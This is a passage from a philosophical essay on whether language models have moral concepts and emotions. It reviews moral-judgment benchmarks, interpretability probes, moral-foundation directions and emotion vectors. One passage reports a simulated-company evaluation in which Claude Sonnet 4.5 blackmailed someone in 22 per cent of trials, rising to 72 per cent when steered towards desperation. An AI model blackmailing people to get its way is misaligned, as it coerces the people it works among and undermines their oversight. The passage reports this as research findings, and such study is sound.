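| The reasons for and against each act | Not wrong | 85 of 100 |

If we score the predictors by how often they match the panel, the one that repeats the panel's mistake scores highest. It applies "wrong" to whatever people call wrong, so the inverted-commas reading fits it. The other two can give verdicts that differ from everyone's on the panel, so they are not tracking what people call wrong.

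The ten cases can't show whether the model tracks reactions under good conditions or reasons, but the five original disagreements might. Suppose that in each of those five, a nurse treated a foreign patient before a local one who had arrived later, and the panel knew all the facts, considered them calmly and condemned her. If the model predicts reactions under good conditions, it has made five errors and should change its answers if it sees the panel's verdicts. If it tracks reasons, it should keep its answers unless the panel points out something it had missed, such as a local patient in urgent need.

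One could reply that the panel was prejudiced, so conditions weren't good, but deciding which reactions count as prejudiced requires a judgment about reasons. Johnston also rules out defining good conditions as whatever conditions make people judge correctly.

Suppose now that the panel is misled after Delphi's training has ended. Delphi would still answer "not wrong" in the ten cases, and would look as though it tracked reasons. But it would give this answer only because it is what Jiang and colleagues call a "neural snapshot" of its training data, which came from the panel's earlier reactions. If its developers retrained it on the panel's new answers, it would learn to answer "wrong". We can't tell what a predictor tracks without checking how it responds to new information about the panel.

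A simple test is to ask the predictor two questions about each of the ten cases, "Was this wrong?" and "What will the panel say?" Someone who has the concept of wrongness and knows the whole story will answer "no" to the first and "that it was wrong" to the second. A predictor of actual reactions can give only one answer to both. Delphi had no separate way to answer the second question, though it scored better when statements contained the word "should", which shows that it was sensitive to some difference between how things are and how people want them to be.

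Passing the test would not prove that a system means what people mean by "wrong". People have written a great deal about misled juries and unjust majorities, and a model trained on those texts could learn to predict what a thoughtful person would say about such cases. It would then be tracking the reactions of a better panel. As with Michael Smith's blind speaker, accurate use would not settle whether the system had mastered the word. Failing the test, however, can show that a system means only "what people call wrong", which a score for agreement with people cannot show.

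### Testing competence instead of agreement

Real models also show that matching people's verdicts is different from responding to circumstances as people do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed the stories in one of three ways:

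- They spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do.
- They described the victims' suffering vividly.
- They replaced strangers with someone close, such as family.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People shifted most when the victims were close to them and least when the story spelled out the benefits, whereas most models shifted most in response to the benefits. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65 per cent of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on 35 per cent. But OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's when the story described suffering (0.61, against 0.50 for GPT-4o mini) or spelled out benefits (0.52, against 0.40).

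With only twenty dilemmas, the rankings of particular models may not hold up. The correlations also have a problem in principle, since they measure how closely a model matches people's shifts rather than their verdicts. Whether it is more acceptable to break a rule for family than for strangers is itself a moral question, and people may be wrong about it.

Haas and colleagues argued in 2026, in work that Sauter and Schirmer cite, that tests should address what they call moral multidimensionality, the fact that moral decisions are sensitive to many moral and non-moral factors. One way to do this is to change one factor at a time and see whether the verdict changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. Delphi would have done badly on the second part. It shouldn't have judged the drum practice rude because it moved from 12:15 to 12:30, or killing a bear less wrong because the bear was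 ugly rather than cute.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' opinions. Only 33 also asked the models to justify their verdicts, 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent, and 3 tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. Almost all the papers described cases in a way that already picked out what mattered morally. Snoswell and colleagues found only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to work out which details were relevant.

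They propose three changes:

1. Test models on unfiltered information, to measure what they call *moral sensitivity*, the ability to notice which facts matter.
2. Score the quality of a model's reasoning, and its *steerability*, meaning how well it can adopt a different moral outlook on request.
3. Replace the single correct answer with checks on whether verdicts are consistent and fall within the range that reasonable people could accept.

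Testing moral sensitivity seems the most useful way to decide whether a system has moral concepts. Delphi's users had already picked out what mattered morally when they described a situation as "torturing a cat". A person who has the concept of cruelty can also notice that a cat is being tortured without being told. Scoring justifications helps too, but a model could learn to predict justifications as Delphi learned to predict verdicts, so the scores are better evidence when the cases are new.

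Steerability is more ambiguous evidence. Edith could recite the case for and against eating meat without knowing which was right, and a model that can be steered to reason as a strict utilitarian or as a Kantian may be doing the same. This ability would make it a useful adviser for people with different outlooks, but it doesn't show that the model holds either view.

Snoswell and colleagues separate understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and argue that language models' understanding far exceeds their conduct. An externalist would describe such a model much as she describes Patrick, who agrees that he ought to help but doesn't. Because checking an answer is usually easier than producing a good one, Snoswell and colleagues suggest that developers could use a model's moral understanding to score behaviour during training. Delphi had a small role of this kind. Jiang and colleagues connected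 it to a program that wrote short stories. The program produced five possible next sentences at a time, and Delphi's scores determined which one went into the story. People rated these stories as kinder and fairer than those the program wrote without Delphi.

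## Moral and emotional representations in current language models

Delphi's answers could not show whether it tracked wrongness or only what people call wrong. Researchers have since developed ways to examine and alter a language model's internal states while it produces an answer. These methods help investigate whether "wrong" corresponds to anything in current models besides a record of people's opinions, and whether the models have any state that plays the role of guilt or indignation.

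### Linear probes and component removal

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer until it predicts the next word. A linear probe is a simple formula for extracting a yes-or-no fact from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights that work best on examples they have labelled, then test the probe on new examples. The weights also define a *direction* in the space of hidden states, pointing from "no" towards "yes".

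A probe can score well by reading something that merely accompanies what its label names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's hidden state for an act had only two entries, one for being wrong and one for being widely condemned:

| Act | Wrong | Widely condemned |
|---|---|---|
| Mugging a stranger | 1 | 1 |
| Helping a lost child | 0 | 0 |
| Trading slaves in a port where nearly everyone approves | 1 | 0 |
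| Harmlessly breaking a taboo | 0 | 1 |

A probe fitted only to the mugging and the lost child can be right every time by tracking either column alone. Researchers could tell which column it tracks only by testing it on the slave trade and the taboo.

Even when a probe detects the right property, the model may not use that information. Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the model. They can remove a component, usually by replacing its output with its average output, and measure how much the answer changes. They can copy a component's output from one text into the processing of another. They can also *steer* the model by adding a direction to its hidden state. The components they study are often attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones.

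### The same machinery for theft and rudeness

Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified", and researchers find an attention head that changes this answer. The head might respond to moral content, to any judgment about how people behave, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, distinguished these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

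The study used 227 pairs of short phrases that differed by a word or two. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. A third group described events that were nobody's doing, such as the harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Five people who didn't know the expected results gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other standards 0.2. Each phrase appeared both with and without the word "morally" after it.

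For each pair, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase while copying in one head's output from the better phrase, and measured how far this moved the model towards words like "good" and "acceptable". They repeated this for every head to find each one's share of the total effect. In each model, the ten heads that an earlier search had picked out as the most "moral" had about the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about other standards, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

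When the word "morally" was present, removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by about 23 per cent in moral pairs and 28 per cent in pairs about other standards. On 400 scenarios written by other researchers, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. But the heads also had a large effect when the phrase was about winning or losing a raffle, where there is no conduct to judge.

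Many of the finer-grained features that had looked moral turned out to respond to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99 per cent as active for a phrase like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a moral phrase.

The models could still tell the standards apart. When they completed a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they favoured the same standard as the human raters 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Removing or swapping the direction that carried this information weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested, so the information had some effect on verdicts.

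A model like this might do well on the test that Blair gave to psychopaths, because it has information about which violations are moral and which are conventional, even though it uses nearly the same mechanisms to condemn both. This overlap is no reason to deny that the model has moral concepts, just as using the same arithmetic for a restaurant bill and a tax return is no reason to deny that a person has the concept of tax. Liga and colleagues take no side on whether human moral judgment has mechanisms of its own.

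The study used fairly small models and short English phrases, and it measured how models complete sentences, not how they answer in conversation. The heads were also less clearly necessary when the models chose between two labelled options. In that task, removing them did more damage than removing any of the random sets of heads in only about half of the models.

### Moral foundations inside the models

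Moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, holds that human moral judgment draws on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Liberty was added later. If a language model had separate internal representations of these concerns, that would be some evidence that it does more than attach approving or disapproving words to sentences.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of the foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote or collected about 200 scenarios for each foundation and about 200 more about breaches of social convention. To find a direction for each foundation, they took the average hidden state for its scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.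 In all seven models that had not yet been trained as assistants, posts about each foundation were separated from the comparison posts along the matching direction, by between a slight 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations.

Steering along these directions changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. For example, adding more of the loyalty direction increased the weight the answers gave to loyalty, and subtracting it reduced that weight. The effect was orderly in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence against "moral mimicry", in which a model superficially matches patterns in its training text and has no stable organisation of its own.

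The result is evidence against a mimic with no internal organisation. But predicting people well also requires some internal organisation. To predict how a person who prizes loyalty would fill in a questionnaire, a model has to represent what prizing loyalty involves. Steering might just change which kind of person it predicts.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a linear probe for each of six moral foundations in three models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each probe was trained to separate moral sentences from neutral ones matched for length, structure and topic. The probes did no better than chance on a model at the very start of training, but were nearly always right after it had spent a few thousand steps learning to predict text. He then compared the foundations by the cosine between their probes' directions, which is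 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions, such as past against present tense. So the foundations are distinct in these models but share something.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. He attributes the arrangement to patterns in how people write about moral matters. This is plausible, but he infers it from the failure of the theory's prediction and does not show that the arrangement matches word counts. The test was also too weak to rule the groups out. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result could not have reached the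 usual threshold for statistical significance.

Even if the arrangement does come from text, the models may represent more than what people say. Text-only models learn how colours are related, which shows that writing can carry structure nobody set out to describe. But these studies can't show that the models represent more than opinion, because they use cases like mocking a crying child, which is both wrong and widely condemned, as are the mugging and the lost child in the invented table. A better study would use cases like the misled panel of judges, find one direction for "this was wrong" and another for "the panel will call this wrong", and check whether removing one left the other intact. Even then, the model might only be tracking what a better panel would say.

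Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the part the foundations share is moral. Moral sentences also tend to be upsetting, and he did not compare them with sentences that were emotionally charged but morally neutral. If the shared part is emotional, the probes may have detected something closer to "this upsets people" than to "this is wrong".

### Emotions that the models read about

A first step towards finding out whether models have emotional responses is to test whether emotion changes their verdicts. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.1 add a feeling to first-person accounts of everyday conduct, so that somebody who bought a puppy from a breeder did so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. They call this emotion induction, but the emotions belong to the narrators. Seven models then rated how acceptable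 the conduct was from 1 to 7.

Positive feelings generally raised the ratings and negative ones often lowered them, especially in small models. The average shifts were +1.21 and −1.15 for Qwen-3-8B, but +0.12 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1. The researchers also used sets of reasonable and unreasonable claims about what a person deserves. For example, someone might claim to be justified in expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary (reasonable) or because they cheated on him (unreasonable). When the researchers added a feeling to every claim in a set, models sometimes rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones. This happened in up to 20 per cent of sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but 3 or 4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

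Some of these shifts may be sensible. Remorse is a negative feeling but raised ratings, and people also tend to think better of someone who regrets what they did. It is harder to defend a shift that makes an unreasonable claim look better than a reasonable one. Saim and Jiang report that people do not show the models' pattern, since four human raters gave slightly higher ratings when either kind of feeling was present. But four is a very small sample, and one of the raters did show the pattern.

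None of this suggests that the models had feelings or any similar state. They responded to information about someone else's emotions, which Edith could also have done while on her drug.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied costly punishment, in which an observer sees unfair treatment and can give something up to punish it. It compared 4,068 simulated participants run by language models with 1,159 adults, across 796,100 decisions. The models described emotions as their own. They reported stronger negative emotion when the treatment was more unfair, and punished more. They also punished more when the researchers prompted them to report their emotions. People weighed the unfairness against what they would have to give up, whereas the models gave that loss less weight and punished in an almost all-or-nothing way. Two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and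 DeepSeek-R1, came closer to human behaviour.

Prompting for emotions changed the decisions, which shows that the reports influenced them. But a model's report becomes part of the text it continues. A model that has learned how outraged people behave is likely to continue as an outraged person would after writing that it is outraged, whether or not the word describes anything inside it.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* raises the same problem with harmless taboos, like the story of Mark and Julie. The paper tested GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5, whose verdicts were similar to people's but slightly more lenient. How wrong a model called an act depended on how bothersome it rated the act, not how harmful, and people's intuitions seem to work the same way. The bother ratings, however, are the models' self-reports. When GPT-5 worked as an agent that could carry out requests, it condemned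 such acts but often helped with them anyway, although it always refused requests that showed explicit malice.

GPT-5's behavior looks like that of Patrick, who agreed that he ought to help a stranger but couldn't be bothered, though it may be closer to that of a librarian who lends a book she disapproves of because she thinks the choice is the reader's. The librarian comparison is more plausible because the acts harmed nobody.

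### Emotion vectors

The strongest evidence that models have something like emotional states comes from their internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them an *emotion vector* for each word, such as "guilty", "desperate" or "blissful".

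The vectors seem to track what a message means, since they responded to situations as well as to emotional vocabulary. In one test message, meant to evoke guilt without naming it, a user had been at a party and forgotten their mother's birthday. In another test, the researchers varied only the dose of a painkiller that a user mentioned taking, and the vectors' activity changed with the dose.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, as used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping someone cheat old people out of their savings scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering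 with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

Steering with the vectors also changed how often the model misbehaved. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that, when the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone in a simulated company, it did so 22 per cent of the time without steering. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero.

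Sofroniew and colleagues call these states *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional people and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that the term doesn't imply any subjective experience.

### Function, feeling and simulation

Whether a functional emotion is the kind of response sentimentalists have in mind depends first on what an emotion is. On a functionalist view, guilt is whatever state arises when a creature takes itself to have done wrong, keeps the creature's attention on the wrong and prompts it to make amends. If a state in a model did all this, it would be guilt, whatever the model was made of.

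The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept much of this. They don't require a body or even conscious feeling, and they point out that a group can have a collective fear that no single body contains. But they doubt that the emotion vectors meet the functional standard. They argue that emotions both interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganise how a creature processes everything else, for example by narrowing its attention and speeding up its decisions. They see partial evidence of the first function in Claude but think the second is missing, because the vectors change what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the context.

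One of their arguments is less convincing. They observe that the same human emotion produces different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, and conclude that a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion. But Sofroniew and colleagues made each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which would produce a consistent vector even if the individual cases varied a great deal. The comparison with brains is also uncertain. A comment from Stanford's Luo Lab calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains, and the same doubt applies to drawing conclusions about language models from brains.

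Their point about reorganised processing is stronger, and researchers could test it by steering a model with the "afraid" vector and measuring whether its attention heads concentrate on threats for the rest of a long task. For moral concepts, the "guilty" vector matters more. It would do much of what Kauppinen thinks guilt does if it made a model look for the particular harm it had done and repair it, but much less if it only made the model apologise more.

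A sceptic can say that the model is writing the part of an emotional person. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some support for this, since they compare the model to an author and the assistant, Claude, to a character. The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, somebody in a story or the assistant, rather than continuously tracking any one character's state. Similarly, a novelist can describe a murderer's guilt without the guilt being hers.

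The comparison with a novelist's character is imperfect, because the character can't do anything outside the novel. When a language model controls a computer, the assistant's simulated desperation can lead to a real blackmail message. This makes the state important for safety, but the sceptic can accept that without accepting that the desperation is real, just as an actor who gets carried away may really hit someone without being angry.

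Researchers could tell a model to judge acts as Data the android would, and check whether its vectors for guilt and anger stopped activating while its verdicts stayed the same. If so, the vectors would not be producing the verdicts, and their activation would depend on the character the model was playing.

Finally, one can hold that only a felt emotion counts as the relevant response, so none of this matters unless there is something it is like to be the model. Intervention experiments can't settle whether the model feels anything, because they measure only behaviour and internal activity.

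### Which accounts need feeling

The accounts of concept possession in earlier sections ask for very different things, so the same evidence about models counts for much more on some than on others:

| Account | What it requires | Would a functional emotion be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Learning the word from a community and deferring to it | No emotion needed |
| Inferential role | Drawing the right inferences | No emotion needed |
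| Hills, on moral understanding | Explaining verdicts and judging similar cases | No emotion needed |
| Motivational internalism | Some motivation to act on the judgment, at least in a rational person | Yes, if it motivates in the right way |
| Oliver-Skuse | Emotions that rationally compel evaluative beliefs | Only if an emotion need not be felt |
| Kauppinen, on fully grasping value | An experience that itself calls for a response | No |
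| Blaiklock, on understanding why an emotion is appropriate | Knowing what it is like to value something | No |
| Zagzebski | Feeling the emotion, or a memory trace of having felt it | No |

Internalism is the most favourable to language models of the accounts that require some response, because it requires a motive, and a motive need not feel like anything. Emotion vectors change which activities a model chooses, as motives do. But internalism requires the motive to come from the moral judgment itself, and in the steering experiments it came from researchers adding the vectors to the model's hidden state. GPT-5 was also willing to help with acts it had condemned, which suggests that its moral judgments don't always motivate it much.

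Oliver-Skuse's condition has a similar gap, even if functional emotions count as emotions, because it requires the emotion to be the thinker's reason for the belief. If researchers add the "hostile" vector and the model then rates an activity lower, they have caused the lower rating without giving the model a reason for it, much as a drug that made someone irritable might make her call a harmless remark rude.

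To come closer to meeting the condition, a model would need an emotional state that arose from the act it was judging and led it to call the act wrong. It would also need to be able to discount that emotion on learning that it was unmerited, as the woman who feels guilty about working on Sundays can. Sofroniew and colleagues have shown that the vectors respond to situations and influence choices. It would take a further experiment to show that a model's verdict on an act depends on the guilt or anger that the same act evokes, and that the model corrects the verdict when the emotion doesn't fit.
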